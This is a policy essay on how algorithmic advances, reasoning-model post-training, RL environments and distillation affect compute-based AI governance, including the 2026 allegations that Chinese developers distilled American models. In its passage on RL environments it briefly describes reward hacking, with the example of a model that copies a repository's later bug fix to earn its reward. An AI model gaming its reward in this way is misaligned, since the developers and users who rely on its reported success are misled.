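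For a capability of this kind, the years in the table above are the time available to prepare. Pilz and colleagues want large developers to test for dangerous capabilities early and share the results with governments, so that officials can use all of that time.

### Can anyone control an algorithm?

Companies already slow the spread of better algorithms to some extent by keeping their methods secret. Pilz and colleagues note that unpublished advances then spread only through leaks or independent discovery. Independent discovery may be quite fast. Forethought argues that methods which pay off at scale become easier to discover as developers train larger models, because their advantage grows large enough to notice. If nobody had invented the Transformer, a badly built one in 2026 might still beat an LSTM 100-fold, compared with 1,000-fold for a well-built one. If so, secrecy works best against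 developers with little compute, who cannot run the experiments that would reveal the method.

Company secrecy also makes it harder for governments to set compute thresholds. An official who does not know a developer's methods cannot say how capable a model trained with 10²⁵ FLOP will be.

A publication norm would go further, with researchers and companies agreeing to delay or withhold certain methods. It would bind only those who chose to follow it, and it could not recall anything already published. In Patel and Han's experiment, which used only public recipes, six years of model improvements lowered the compute requirement 3.7-fold for someone training at 10¹⁹ FLOP. This suggests that withholding such methods would deny a small group too little to justify making ordinary research harder to check.

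The case is better for particular methods. Barnett singles out distributed training, which spreads one training run across many sites. This could let a developer combine clusters that are each too small to attract monitoring, even if it doesn't make training cheaper. Frontier companies and smaller groups were still publishing research on distributed training in 2026.

Barnett also considers legal restrictions on research, as part of an international agreement to cap training compute. They would cover work that raises general AI capabilities or advances distributed training, and ideally leave other research alone. To check compliance, inspectors could track leading researchers and interview them regularly. This could work because few people can meaningfully advance the frontier, and a government that recruited many of them for a secret project would have trouble hiding their absence.

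Barnett acknowledges that restrictions on algorithmic research could fail. Researchers could move to countries that refuse to cooperate. States that will not open military data centres to inspectors are unlikely to open classified research programmes, and even a state with no such programme would struggle to prove it. If AI systems can do the research, interviewing people will not reveal most of it. Barnett still thinks governments would need some restrictions on research if they wanted to hold back AI for more than a few months, because algorithmic progress would otherwise undermine any cap on compute.

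Forethought's argument weakens that case without removing it. If most gains depend on scale, a cap on compute would also slow algorithmic progress, and governments would have less need to police research. *AI 2040*, a proposal that Forethought discusses, would let the largest training runs grow from 10²⁶ to 10³² FLOP by 2035 while slowing the search for better algorithms. By the same logic, these larger runs would keep making new methods more valuable and easier to find, so the restrictions would become less likely to succeed as the need for them grew.

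How far a compute cap could replace limits on research depends on post-training methods, whose dependence on scale nobody has measured properly. Almost all the evidence that algorithmic gains depend on scale comes from pre-training loss. Forethought suspects that reinforcement learning also works poorly below a certain scale, but says the evidence is only suggestive. If small developers can improve post-training with modest amounts of compute, a cap would not stop them, and the compute needed for a dangerous capability would keep falling despite the cap.

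## How much depends on post-training data and know-how?

Officials estimating a model's capability could largely ignore post-training while it took only about 1% of training compute, but they no longer could once reasoning models arrived. OpenAI previewed the first, o1, in September 2024. After a small amount of extra training, o1 did far better at mathematics and science than GPT-4o, the model OpenAI probably built it on. Several other developers had reasoning models within months.

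### From imitation to practice

Post-training usually starts with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate worked examples. One good example per problem is enough, but an expert or another model has to write it.

Reinforcement learning needs only a problem and a way to check the answer. In GRPO, a widely used method from DeepSeek, the model attempts each problem several times, and a grader gives each attempt a reward r, often 1 for success and 0 for failure. In simplified form, the "advantage" of attempt *i* is

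A_i = r_i − mean(r)

If 4 of 16 attempts succeed, the mean reward is 0.25, so each success gets an advantage of +0.75 and each failure gets −0.25. Training then makes the model more likely to produce text like the successful attempts. If all 16 attempts get the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from them.

On hard problems, attempts that work through the steps and check them succeed more often, so the model gradually learns to reason at length. DeepSeek's R1-Zero, an experimental model that learned to reason through RL alone, scored 10% on the 2024 AIME at the start of RL and 71% after 8,000 training steps, according to Epoch AI.

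### Buying capability with thinking time

Long reasoning uses more inference compute. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (Ellis-Mohr, Nayak and Varshney, 2025) distinguishes sequential scaling, where a model reasons for longer in one attempt, from parallel scaling, where it makes many attempts and keeps the best or most common answer. If a model writes a working program 5% of the time and its attempts are independent, it has a 96% chance of writing at least one working program in 64 attempts. This helps only if a set of tests or some other check can identify the program that works.

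Accuracy tends to rise with the logarithm of inference compute. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) examines an argument by the philosopher Toby Ord, who compared two curves that OpenAI published with o1. A hundred times more inference compute raised the AIME score from about 20% to 80%, while a hundred times more RL compute raised it only from about 33% to 66%. Ord concluded that matching the gain from the extra inference would take roughly 10,000 times more RL compute. Epoch AI is cautious about that figure because OpenAI left the numbers off the compute axis and RL methods have probably improved since.

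A user with more chips can therefore get more out of the same weights, and legal thresholds based on training compute do not cover this gain. But the cost of running a model at a given level of capability falls five- to tenfold a year. In an example from Epoch AI, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens in April 2025 to score 27% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. By December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million, at roughly a third of the cost. So a capability that only rich users can afford at first may be cheap two years later.

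How a developer trains a model also affects how much the model gains from thinking longer. In one experiment, *Budget Internalization* (2026) trained a small Qwen model on hard problems with a limit of about 8,000 tokens per attempt. The model's AIME score at that limit rose by 41 percentage points. But with 64,000 tokens, it scored 22 points lower than the original model, apparently because it had learned to stop early. Training on easier problems, which the model could usually finish within the limit, preserved its ability to use extra tokens.

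### Why a little reasoning training adds so much

In Epoch AI's comparison, GPT-4o scored 48% on GPQA Diamond, the hard subset of GPQA, and 50% on MATH Level 5, while o1 at its highest reasoning setting scored 77% and 95%. The extra training probably took less than 10% of GPT-4o's pre-training compute. Using the same compute for more pre-training would hardly have raised the scores. The equation that Mertens and colleagues fitted to MMLU-Pro scores implies that 10% more compute raises a score of 50% to about 51%.

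Part of the explanation is that post-training started small. Epoch AI estimates that tripling post-training compute became at least as useful as tripling pre-training compute. If a developer uses 100 units of compute on pre-training and one on post-training, tripling pre-training takes 200 more units, while tripling post-training takes two. Each extra unit of post-training is then about a hundred times as useful. This advantage shrinks as post-training grows, and disappears once the two stages use the same amount of compute.

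RL also draws on abilities that models gain in pre-training. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) studied this with chess, where a program can check every move. They pre-trained models of up to a billion parameters on human games, fine-tuned them on reasoning traces, and then ran RL on chess puzzles. RL made models much more likely to solve a puzzle on the first try. Among the larger models, though, it barely changed the chance that at least one of 16 tries would succeed. So RL mostly made the models more reliable at what they could already do occasionally, although on hard puzzles it also led them to correct moves they had almost never chosen before.

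Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* estimates that GPT-4o would have needed about nine times as much pre-training compute to match o1 on GPQA Diamond. Across several tests and models, the gain from reasoning is equivalent to around ten times as much pre-training compute, though individual estimates range from 1 to 100. A comparison of two Claude models suggests that training and longer thinking each contribute roughly a factor of three. Training is a one-time cost, but users pay for the thinking with every question, and in that comparison extended thinking made the newer Claude model write 10 to 20 times as many tokens.

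These estimates depend on guesses about which model each company started from. The gains also vary by task. About a tenth of the benchmarks that Epoch AI checked showed almost no improvement, and models improved only slightly at writing fiction and working out where a photograph was taken. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found acceleration on three measures concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a computer can easily check the answer, but no acceleration on a fourth that gave models only five tries and no outside tools.

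### What GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 reveal

OpenAI used this cheaper approach to make GPT-5 outperform GPT-4.5 on many tasks with less training compute. In Epoch AI's illustrative example, spending $20 million on pre-training and $2 million on post-training with the new methods could match the results of spending $200 million and $2 million with the old ones. The saving applies only to the final training run.

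OpenAI could have applied the same methods to GPT-4.5. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI lacked the time, the compute for experiments and enough good post-training data, while competitors such as Anthropic were ahead in coding. A larger model also makes every practice attempt slower and more expensive. SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science* reports that OpenAI used GPT-4o as the base for o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series, and that 18 months of progress therefore came from post-training alone. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI may have built o3 on GPT-4.1 instead.

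DeepSeek-R1 shows how little compute a follower may need. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek trained it with about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, against a speculative 4 × 10²⁵ for o1, which had similar benchmark scores. The tenfold difference probably comes from the lower compute used to train DeepSeek's base model, V3, rather than from better RL. Pre-training V3 took 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, most of R1's total, and the o1 estimate assumes that OpenAI's post-training compute was small too.

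Estimates of R1's RL compute also conflict. Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale* gives 6 × 10²³ FLOP, about 20% of pre-training. A simple calculation gives a similar total. Generating a token takes about 2 operations per active parameter and learning from it takes another 6, so 37 billion active parameters and 2 trillion tokens require 8 × (3.7 × 10¹⁰) × (2 × 10¹²), or 5.9 × 10²³ FLOP. However, *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) cites 100,000 chip-hours for R1-Zero, only 3.75% of pre-training. Even at the chips' top speed for low-precision arithmetic, those hours would supply only about 5.4 × 10²³ FLOP. Unless R1 needed far more RL than R1-Zero, the 20% figure is probably too high.

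### Is RL becoming as compute-hungry as pre-training?

Developers have quickly increased the compute they use for RL. If RL had continued to use so little, training compute would have become a poor guide to who can build a strong reasoning model. OpenAI trained o3 with ten times as much compute as o1, a figure that almost certainly covers only the reasoning stage, and released o3 four months after o1. Epoch AI predicted in May 2025 that at this pace, RL compute would reach the limit set by total training compute within about a year. If RL compute starts at 1% of pre-training compute and grows tenfold every four months, while pre-training compute grows fourfold a year, the two are equal after ten months.

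Frontier developers publish too little to confirm that this has happened. The available figures vary enormously.

| Model | Compute for RL or post-training | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-reasoning (Microsoft) | under 10²⁰ FLOP | under 0.01% of pre-training |
| Llama-Nemotron Ultra (Nvidia) | about 10²³ FLOP | under 1% of pre-training |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 10²³ to 6 × 10²³ FLOP | about 4% to 20% of pre-training |
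| Composer 2.5 (Cursor) | not published | 85% of the compute budget |

Microsoft and Nvidia needed little RL partly because Microsoft first trained on reasoning written by OpenAI's o3-mini, and Nvidia on reasoning written by R1. The 85% figure, from *Model Drop*, covers all of Cursor's own post-training.

Composer 2.5, released in May 2026, is the most useful of these cases for judging how far followers can get. Cursor, which makes a programming tool, started from the open weights of Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, trained them further on code and then ran RL on simulated programming work. Composer 2.5 scored 63.2% on Cursor's own benchmark, against 64.8% for Anthropic's Opus 4.7 at its highest setting. It also ranked third on an independent index of coding agents, according to *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*. So a company can get close to the frontier in one field without pre-training a large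 model of its own. But Cursor says in *Composer 2.5* that its next model will be much larger and trained from scratch with SpaceXAI, using ten times the total compute.

Research on how to divide a training budget suggests that both pre-training and RL matter. In the chess experiments, the best share for RL rose from 5% to 32% as the budget for a 20-million-parameter model grew. Shen and colleagues also found that models with more pre-training started RL at a higher level and improved faster, and they saw the same pattern in a small mathematics model. Rush likewise reports in *A technical report on Composer 2* that better pre-training improved later RL. In the theoretical model in *An Analytical Model of Compute-limited Multistage Training Pipelines* (2026), however, the best share for RL falls again at large budgets, and pre-training always keeps the largest share. Neither the chess experiments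 nor the theoretical study comes close to frontier scale.

As RL grows, total training compute should again become a better indicator of who leads, but officials will find it harder to interpret. Developers divide an RL budget between generating attempts, updating the model and grading, and a single FLOP total doesn't show this split (Wilhelm, 2026, *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?*). Denain and Wu note that RL also gets less arithmetic out of each chip than pre-training does. An official who converts chip-hours into FLOP at the pre-training rate will therefore overestimate the total.

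### What is a good recipe worth?

Know-how is hard to measure, but Khatri and colleagues came close by comparing RL methods over more than 400,000 chip-hours. They fitted each method's success rate R, on problems held back from training, to an S-shaped curve:

R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

R₀ is the success rate at the start, A is the ceiling, C is the RL compute, C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half its possible gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises. With B at 2, about the value for their best recipe in one comparison, a model makes 94% of the possible gain by four times C_mid. After that, more compute adds little unless the developer changes the method, the model or the data.

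Some training choices raise the model's performance ceiling, while others only help it reach that ceiling sooner. In one test, doing the last step of the model's calculation at higher numerical precision raised the ceiling from 52% to 61%. Small experiments can mislead, because some methods that do best at small scale fall behind at larger scale. But a curve fitted to the first half of a 100,000-hour run predicted the second half well, so a developer with a stable recipe can forecast the result before paying for the full run.

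A larger model overtook a smaller one's best result with a sixth of the RL compute, which again favours developers with more resources. But Khatri and colleagues, several of whom worked at Meta, published their recipe and the code for fitting the curves, so anyone can now read what took them 400,000 chip-hours to learn.

### Tasks, graders and the people who make them

A training recipe is of little use without tasks for the model to practise on. Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people at AI developers and their suppliers for *An FAQ on reinforcement learning environments* (2026). An environment might be a copy of a spreadsheet program, and one of its tasks might be to build a table of revenue by region, which a grader compares with a correct version. The first environments covered mathematics and coding, and demand is now growing for ones that cover office work and longer tasks involving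 several programs.

| Item | Typical price |
|---|---|
| One task | $200 to $2,000, rarely $20,000 |
| Copy of a simple website | about $20,000 |
| Copy of a complex product such as Slack | about $300,000 |
| Supplier contract | six or seven figures a quarter |
| Exclusive rights | four to five times the ordinary price |

Anthropic reportedly discussed spending over $1 billion on environments in a year. At $200 to $2,000 per task, that would buy between half a million and five million tasks. Frontier developers still spend far more on chips. Barber and Denain cite a projection of about $19 billion for OpenAI's research and training compute in 2026. They also cite an estimate that developers spend about $2,400 on compute for each task during RL, so a cheap but faulty task can waste more money than it saves.

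The interviewees worried most about reward hacking, where a model earns the reward without doing the task. For example, a model asked to fix a bug may look up the repaired version in the project's later history. Closing such loopholes takes many rounds of testing. Several interviewees also wanted tasks easy enough that a model succeeds at least 2% to 3% of the time at first. At a 2% success rate, a batch of 16 attempts has only a 28% chance of containing any success, so the model learns nothing from most batches.

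One founder said that experts who can write tasks are fairly easy to find, but that managing them and checking their work is harder. Contractors may, for instance, secretly use a language model to do the work. Another founder said that developers behind the frontier often prefer fine-tuning on examples because large-scale RL is difficult to run. This is some evidence that know-how still separates leading developers from the rest.

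Post-training choices may also explain why the company that spends the most on compute does not lead in every area. OpenAI spent more on compute than Anthropic in 2025. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had the highest overall ECI score, 166, but on software engineering it scored 164, behind Claude Fable 5.1 at 167, according to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*.

### How long does know-how stay private?

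OpenAI had reportedly worked on reasoning models since 2023, and it published few details of how it trained o1. DeepSeek released R1 about four months after the o1 preview. It must have had a working method even earlier, because it trained V3 partly on the outputs of a previous version of R1. DeepSeek then published its approach and released R1's weights, so others could use R1 to train their own models.

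Once one developer has shown that something is possible, others put serious effort into it, a pattern Epoch AI compares to the four-minute mile. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2 within seven months. A follower still has to find out which details matter and then spend perhaps three months on a new training run, while the leader keeps improving. Secrecy about a method may protect a lead for some months, but it is unlikely to keep a capability from well-funded followers for two years.

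Researchers also take methods with them when they change jobs. Some move from OpenAI to smaller companies such as Mistral, while others leave universities and smaller companies for the leading ones, which pay more. Junior researchers earn around $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. After adjusting for living costs, the American salaries are still about twice as high.

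Trade-secret law gives companies some protection. A company can sue a former employee who takes confidential code or documents, and American prosecutors can bring criminal charges. But the law allows competitors to discover a method independently or work it out from a public product. Researchers who leave also still remember which experiments failed, and employers in California, where OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters, generally cannot stop staff from joining a competitor.

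A government could restrict hiring. The American chip rules of October 2022 already require US citizens and residents to get a licence before helping to make advanced chips in China, and a similar rule could cover frontier post-training. It would not stop Chinese developers from using methods they already know or can read about, and it could backfire if it made foreign researchers feel unwelcome. Epoch AI notes that the vast majority of Chinese AI researchers who go to American institutions stay there, so keeping them may do more to protect know-how than restricting the work of those who leave.

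The problem with controlling environment suppliers is different, because there are too many of them. Start-ups and established data companies sell environments, developers build their own, and Hugging Face's *OpenEnv* is a free framework for making and running them. Moonshot used models to generate environments for Kimi K2, including the tasks and grading rules. A licensing rule for ordinary coding or office tasks would mostly raise costs.

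Supplier records could be more useful as a warning. A large order for tasks in a hazardous field would show, before training began, what a developer intended to teach its model. But developers also build environments in-house, partly to keep their training priorities confidential, so a government would need to require reports from them as well.

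## How far does distillation let a follower catch up?

A follower without good post-training data can get much of it by distilling a model that already has the skills. Developers routinely distill their own models to make cheaper versions. The dispute is about companies that distill a competitor's model in violation of its terms of use. Because distillation needs a teacher that already has the capability, it rarely determines who develops that capability first, but it may determine how long others take to catch up.

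### Copying probabilities and copying text

At each step, a language model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability. In the classic form of distillation, which Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues described in 2015, the student learns to match all of these numbers. For one position in a text, the loss is

L = −Σ p_T(v) × ln p_S(v)

Here p_T(v) and p_S(v) are the probabilities that the teacher and the student give to token v. The sum runs over the whole vocabulary, often more than 100,000 tokens. The loss is lowest when the student's probabilities equal the teacher's.

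Paid access to a commercial model usually provides only the finished text. The student then trains on y, the token the teacher actually chose, with the same loss that developers use in pre-training:

L = −ln p_S(y)

Suppose the teacher would continue a sentence with "so" 70% of the time, "therefore" 20% and "thus" 10%. Full probabilities give the student all three figures, while text gives it one word, so it learns the proportions only over many similar examples. If the teacher picks words according to its probabilities, the student's loss on the text equals, on average, its loss on the full probabilities. A follower with only text therefore gets the same training signal with more noise, and can partly compensate by collecting more text.

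A teacher can also supply grades and practice tasks. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) alleges that DeepSeek used Anthropic's model Claude to grade answers against a rubric for reinforcement learning (RL). It adds that some distillers want tens of thousands of RL tasks. Suppliers charge $200 to $2,000 per task, so 20,000 would cost $4 million to $40 million, though tasks written by a model are probably worse than purchased ones.

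### From DeepSeek-R1 to Qwen

DeepSeek published the best-known test of text-only distillation itself, alongside R1 in January 2025. It fine-tuned several of Alibaba's open Qwen2.5 models on 800,000 examples prepared with R1. At about 5,000 tokens each, that is roughly 4 billion tokens. Epoch AI compares the results:

| Model | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
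| Qwen student, 32 billion parameters | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

According to a note in Epoch AI's essay, the student models learned from R1's full probabilities, but DeepSeek's paper describes ordinary fine-tuning on text. The difference matters for policy because a paying customer could fine-tune a student on text from any model that shows its reasoning.

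The largest student kept about nine-tenths of R1's AIME score. It needs about a twentieth of the memory but does a similar amount of arithmetic per token, because R1 uses only 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token. The smallest student kept most of R1's MATH score but little of its science performance on GPQA, a four-option test on which guessing would score 25%.

The fine-tuning was very cheap, at around $1,100 for one pass over 4 billion tokens. By the 6ND rule, that pass takes 7.7 × 10²⁰ FLOP for a 32-billion-parameter model, or about 530 H100-hours at $2 an hour. For a model of that size, distilling from a strong reasoner worked much better than RL alone. When DeepSeek applied large-scale RL directly to the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, the model reached only 47% on the AIME and 55% on GPQA.

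But Alibaba had already trained the base model, Qwen2.5, on 18 trillion tokens. For the 32-billion-parameter version, that comes to about 3.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, close to Epoch AI's estimate for the whole of R1. Distillation supplied the reasoning stage with very little extra compute but did not reduce the compute needed for pre-training. A follower can skip pre-training by downloading a good base model, but still needs a large cluster to train one bigger than any that has been published.

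### How much of a tenfold gap can it cover?

Epoch AI tried to estimate how much compute distillation saves. The Qwen students needed several times less pre-training compute than ordinary models with the same GPQA score, and orders of magnitude less than those with the same MATH score. The large difference between these estimates suggests that neither test is a good guide to general ability.

Broader comparisons show smaller savings. Olmo 3 outperformed the best open models of its size with a sixth of the training tokens, but distillation was only one part of its training method, so Epoch AI treats sixfold as an upper bound on the savings from distillation. OpenAI's "mini" models probably have several times fewer parameters than the models OpenAI distilled them from. Human voters preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini only about 56% of the time, though the small models are noticeably worse at recalling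 facts.

From this patchy evidence, Epoch AI guesses, with low confidence, that distillation shrinks a tenfold compute gap severalfold without closing it. It would be surprised if a student a hundred times smaller than its teacher kept the same broad set of abilities. It also cites Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, for the view that reasoning across many kinds of tasks usually takes large-scale RL. A follower would still have to build the environments and run that training.

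The outputs themselves cost little. Anthropic's 2025 list price for its mid-sized models was $15 per million output tokens, so 4 billion tokens would cost $60,000. Epoch AI estimates that the Chinese company MiniMax may have obtained 100 billion tokens from Claude, which would cost $1.5 million at that price. Lambert thinks this much data could meaningfully improve a model's post-training.

Chips are not much of an obstacle to using the data either. Fine-tuning a model with 37 billion active parameters on all 100 billion tokens would take about 2.2 × 10²² FLOP, which 1,000 H100s could perform in less than a day. For this step, a follower mainly needs access to the teacher. Anthropic argues that distillation at scale requires advanced chips, so export controls limit it too, but this argument holds better for the pre-training before distillation and the RL after it.

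### The allegations, from 2025 to 2026

Almost as soon as R1 appeared, David Sacks, then President Trump's AI adviser, said there was "substantial evidence" that DeepSeek had distilled OpenAI's models, but he gave no details (Fortune, 2025). A year later, OpenAI told a House committee that DeepSeek employees had bypassed OpenAI's access restrictions and systematically collected its models' outputs (Just Security).

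Anthropic published the most detailed figures. It does not sell access to Claude in China, but says Chinese developers gained access through resellers that hide their customers' identities. It accused three companies in February 2026 and a fourth in a June letter to two senators.

| Company | Exchanges with Claude | Alleged targets |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | over 28.8 million | Reasoning, software engineering, long tasks |
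| MiniMax | over 13 million | Coding, use of software tools |
| Moonshot AI | over 3.4 million | Coding, tool use, computer use, vision |
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading, politically safe answers |

SCSP puts the total at no fewer than 44.8 million exchanges, through about 49,000 fraudulent accounts. The rows above add up to 45.35 million. SCSP's figure is probably lower because Anthropic rounded its February total down to 16 million. As SCSP points out, these are one company's allegations, and nobody outside the company has verified the counts.

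Anthropic says it traced some of DeepSeek's accounts to specific researchers, and that account data for Moonshot matched the public profiles of senior staff. It detected MiniMax's campaign while it was still running. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

None of the three companies had publicly answered the February allegations when TechInformed reported them. Alibaba did not immediately respond to a request for comment on the June letter (Freifeld, 2026, *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities*). Anthropic could not say precisely how much the campaigns had improved anyone's models. Jacob Klein, an Anthropic official, told Fox News that the gains were "meaningful" and "substantial", but that the company was confident only that the distillation had happened at scale.

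Reuters' *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (2026) draws on more than 80 Chinese papers and patents. In November, Reuters extended the search to over 300 papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents. These show that Chinese researchers openly train on the outputs of American models, but they do not measure how much a leading commercial model gained from doing so.

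### Do the dates in the government's list add up?

In September 2026 three American agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, made a much stronger claim. Their joint advisory said that distillation is the "core" of development at six Chinese companies, the four that Anthropic named plus StepFun and Z.ai. The agencies think the Chinese government probably knew.

The advisory lists twelve American models that DeepSeek allegedly distilled "to train their R1 and V3 models" between late 2024 and mid-2025. DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and R1 on 20 January 2025. Ten of the twelve correspond clearly to a known release:

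| Alleged teacher | Released |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 |
| Claude 3.7 | February 2025 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash previews | March and April 2025 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | May 2025 |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-5 | August 2025 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 |

Eight of these came out after R1, so they cannot have contributed to the model that caused the alarm in January 2025. (OpenAI never used the names of the other two, "GPT-4 Mini" and "GPT-4 Nano", though it has sold models with similar names.) One innocent explanation is that the agencies used "R1" and "V3" for the whole series, since DeepSeek released an updated R1 in May 2025 and new versions of V3 until late that year. Epoch AI mentions an analysis of characteristic words and phrases that suggested DeepSeek had switched from OpenAI's outputs to Gemini's, which would fit the later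 versions. But Opus 4.1, GPT-5 and Sonnet 4.5 came out after the campaign supposedly ended in mid-2025.

The agencies were careless with other entries too. They say MiniMax's M2, released in October 2025, drew on Gemini 3 Pro, which Google didn't release until November. Their list for Moonshot counts one Google image model twice, under its official name and its nickname, "Nano Banana". It also includes GPT-oss-20b, which OpenAI published for anyone to download and build on.

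The agencies may still be right, since they may have company logs or intelligence they cannot publish. GPT-4 and GPT-4o were available in time to help train the original R1. But the list does not show that either model was used for this, and it mixes lawful use with the kind the agencies condemn.

The agencies also call DeepSeek's $5.6 million training figure misleading because it leaves out the cost of the distilled data. Adding the price of the outputs would hardly change the figure. At Lambert's guess of 10,000 tokens per exchange, the 150,000 exchanges that Anthropic reported come to 1.5 billion tokens, or $22,500 at list price. The larger omissions are the money that American companies spent on the teacher models and the cost of DeepSeek's own earlier research.

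### Did Moonshot copy Fable to make Kimi K3?

Kimi K3 narrowed the American lead to about five ECI points in July 2026, and accusations followed within days. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions on 21 July and said officials were finding "watermarks" of American models in many Chinese ones. The next day, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios accused Moonshot of covertly distilling Anthropic's Fable model to build K3 (Johnson, 2026, *White House accuses Chinese company of distilling Anthropic’s Fable*). According to *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI* (Fedasiuk, 2026), Kratsios also said Moonshot had built a sophisticated platform for copying Fable without detection. The September advisory repeats the charge and calls the amount of Fable 5 data "significant".

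The timing suggests a limit on what Fable could have contributed to K3. Fable 5 was among Anthropic's newest models when the company switched it off worldwide on 12 June, for reasons related to export controls, and K3 came out less than six weeks later. Pre-training a large model usually takes months. If Moonshot did use Fable's outputs, it probably used them in post-training, on top of a base model it already had. The skills the agencies list, such as software engineering and mathematics, are consistent with this.

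This would still be valuable help, since post-training adds the most in coding and mathematics. But it would not explain how Moonshot obtained the base model, or the chips and engineers to train it. The public evidence does not show how much of K3's score came from Fable and how much from Moonshot's own work.

### Core or supplement?

Fedasiuk wants Washington to punish the fraud, but he thinks distillation explains less of China's recent progress than many people in Washington believe. He attributes R1's efficiency mainly to a change in reinforcement learning, and he credits Moonshot itself for its work on "swarms" of cooperating agents. He writes that stopping the distillation campaigns would "slow, not stop" Chinese developers. He cites Lambert, who holds that distillation helps these companies get reasoning behaviour started and that they also do serious research of their own.

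Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* favours sanctions, yet concedes that the public record does not show how central distillation is to any one company. The persistence of distillation campaigns shows that they are worth their cost, but model outputs are so cheap that even a modest benefit would justify them.

The reported volumes do not fit the "core" claim very well. Alibaba and MiniMax account for over 90% of the exchanges that Anthropic counted, but Moonshot, with 8%, had the strongest Chinese model in both November 2025 and mid-2026. This is weak evidence, because the counts include only the exchanges with Claude that Anthropic detected, and a small set of well-chosen examples can be more useful than a large one.

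Better evidence would come from training the same base model twice, with and without the American models' outputs, and giving both versions the same RL. If distillation accounts for most of the follower's capability, the version trained without them should fall far behind, including on unfamiliar tasks. If Fedasiuk is right, that version should end up close after more RL compute and a few more months. The companies could run this test but have no reason to publish the results. An outside laboratory could approximate it with an open base model and outputs bought with permission from the teacher model's developer.

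A long interruption of access would be almost as informative. If Chinese models keep improving at the same rate for six months after their developers lose access to a teacher model, distillation was a supplement. A few weeks without Fable is too short to tell. Investigators with access to training records could also check what share of the post-training data came from American models, though a large share would not prove that the data was necessary.

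Distillation could be the main source of post-training examples at several companies and still account for less than half of their models' overall capability. If so, a government should expect tighter limits on access to the models they distill from to delay these developers by months, perhaps longer in coding and similar fields.

### Can companies keep distillers out?

American developers can check customers more carefully, watch for suspicious use, hide part of the output, or refuse to sell a model at all. Each option also affects people who are not distilling anything.

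Anthropic has tightened *customer checks* on accounts for education, security research and start-ups, because distillers exploited these most often. Students, independent researchers and small companies now have to prove more about themselves, but large corporations with contracts are unaffected. Identity checks work poorly against resellers, who present themselves as the customer. Anthropic says one reseller's network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation traffic with requests from unrelated customers. The House Homeland Security Committee also found that American firms help supply data for training Chinese models, which checks on model access would not stop.

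*Detection* requires finding patterns across accounts, because a single account may look normal. Alibaba's alleged 28.8 million exchanges were spread over 45 days and almost 25,000 accounts, or about 26 exchanges per account per day, which is fewer than many programmers send. The agencies recommend looking for new accounts that immediately run at full capacity and subscriptions with unusually heavy use, but some legitimate customers also fit these descriptions.

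False alarms are a serious problem because distillers are rare. Suppose distillers run 25,000 of a provider's 10 million accounts, and its detector flags 90% of those accounts and 1% of honest ones. It would flag 22,500 distillers and almost 100,000 honest customers. Lowering the false-alarm rate to 0.1% would still leave about 10,000 honest customers flagged. The provider could reduce that number further by sharing information with competitors, but Just Security reports that companies share little because they are unsure what antitrust law permits. Regulators could easily help by issuing a clear statement, as they did for cybersecurity in 2014.

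The agencies also advise companies to subtly alter responses to suspected distillers, so that the data is less useful to them. This is riskier than closing an account, which a customer can appeal, because a customer who receives slightly worse answers may never find out. Researchers who send thousands of similar prompts to test a model's safety look a lot like distillers, and altered responses would spoil their results. Anthropic says it is developing safeguards that would not degrade service for legitimate customers.

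*Hidden reasoning* withholds the text that is most useful for distillation. The models distilled from R1 learned from long worked solutions, and OpenAI has kept its models' raw reasoning private since o1, showing users a summary at most. Anthropic says that DeepSeek responded by asking Claude to reconstruct, step by step, the reasoning behind a finished answer, and that Moonshot later tried something similar. A reconstruction may differ from what the model did, so hiding the original probably makes the training data worse but doesn't stop followers from collecting it. It also means that users pay for reasoning they can't read and have less information for checking an answer, and that outside safety researchers lose a way to study how the model behaves.

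*Withholding a model* is the most reliable of these measures, because nobody can distil outputs they can't get. If a developer keeps a model private for six months, distillers start six months later. But the developer also gives up the revenue that pays for its next chips, and everyone else goes without the model.

Events in June 2026 showed how serious that drawback can be. The Commerce Department restricted Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, fearing that military intelligence users in China and elsewhere would get them, and Anthropic responded by disabling both for all customers. Axios' *Global AI wars* (2026) suggested that leading companies might now hesitate to show their best models. Bloomberg reported on 27 June that the government had cleared Mythos 5 for wider use.

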